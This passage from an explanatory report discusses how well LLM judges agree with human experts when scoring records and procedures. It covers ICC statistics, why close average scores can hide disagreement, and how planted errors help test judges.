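Qwen's average score was the closest to the experts', but it agreed poorly with them on individual records. Lederbauer and colleagues also used a version of the ICC that ignores differences in strictness, and the results were still only 0.12 to 0.30, so strictness does not explain the poor agreement. The standard errors are between 0.06 and 0.15, which leaves the ranking of the judges uncertain, but all of them were far from agreeing closely with the experts.

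Some of the disagreement was about how much a record should contain. One record was correct, and every judge accepted its starting materials and its single step. Its scores still ranged from 2.9 to 5.0, because DeepSeek took marks off for omitting amounts and equipment that the paper never mentioned.

An ICC also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. If most answers are decent, small disagreements make up much of the variation in scores and the ICC is low. Adding badly corrupted answers would raise the ICC without making the judge better at telling decent answers apart. A judge could therefore separate the controls by 50 points and still have a low ICC on ordinary answers.

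### Why close averages can hide disagreement

In *LabCompiler*, Li and colleagues checked their two judges against eight biologists on a sample of 30% of the responses. Two biologists scored each sampled response without knowing which system had written it or what scores the judges had given it. On every task, the biologists' average score was within 1.8 percentage points of the judges'.

Li and colleagues made this comparison carefully, but they report only the gap between the averages. Suppose experts give two repairs 100 and 0, and the judges give them 0 and 100. Both averages are 50, although the judges were as wrong as possible about each repair. Qwen's scores in the table above are a milder, real example.

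Close averages rule out judges that are much too generous or too strict overall. They are also useful for comparing systems, if they are close for each system separately. The published figures combine the systems, so a judge that overrated one and underrated another could also have produced them. The averages can't show whether the *LabCompiler* judges disagreed with the biologists about individual repairs.

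### What experts can miss

Controls make up for some of the weaknesses of comparing a judge with experts. A researcher who plants an error knows it is there, while an expert may overlook it or think it unimportant. In early trials by Chang and colleagues, many annotators either treated any difference from the reference as critical or missed indisputable failures because the text read smoothly. Agreement was so low (an alpha of 0.273) that the researchers rewrote the training material and used a test to select new annotators.

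One record in the study by Lederbauer and colleagues shows how using an expert's score as the standard can reward a judge for missing an error. According to the paper, a superconducting crystal had been grown by the floating-zone technique, in which a narrow molten zone moves along a rod. The record instead listed "flux growth", in which crystals form from a molten solvent. The expert still gave the record 4.5 out of 5. Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek detected the error and gave it 3.5, 3.5 and 2.5. Gemini was the only judge to miss the error, and its score of 4.9 was the closest to the expert's.

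Experts also can't assess how a judge handles an error that isn't in their sample. The *HalluPeer* annotators found 20 false claims in 1,161 reviews, and dangerous mistakes in laboratory procedures could be even rarer. A sample of 80 or 200 procedures might not contain one, but a researcher can plant as many as the test needs.

Planted errors also make a judge's reasons easier to check, because the researcher knows exactly what is wrong. Mahmud could also check reasons with natural bugs, since each buggy module came with a correct version. Two language models compared each judge's explanation with the actual defect, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the models marked as false. Llama 3.3 70B had rejected 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the defect in only 41%. An expert who compared only the verdicts would have counted all 74% as agreement.
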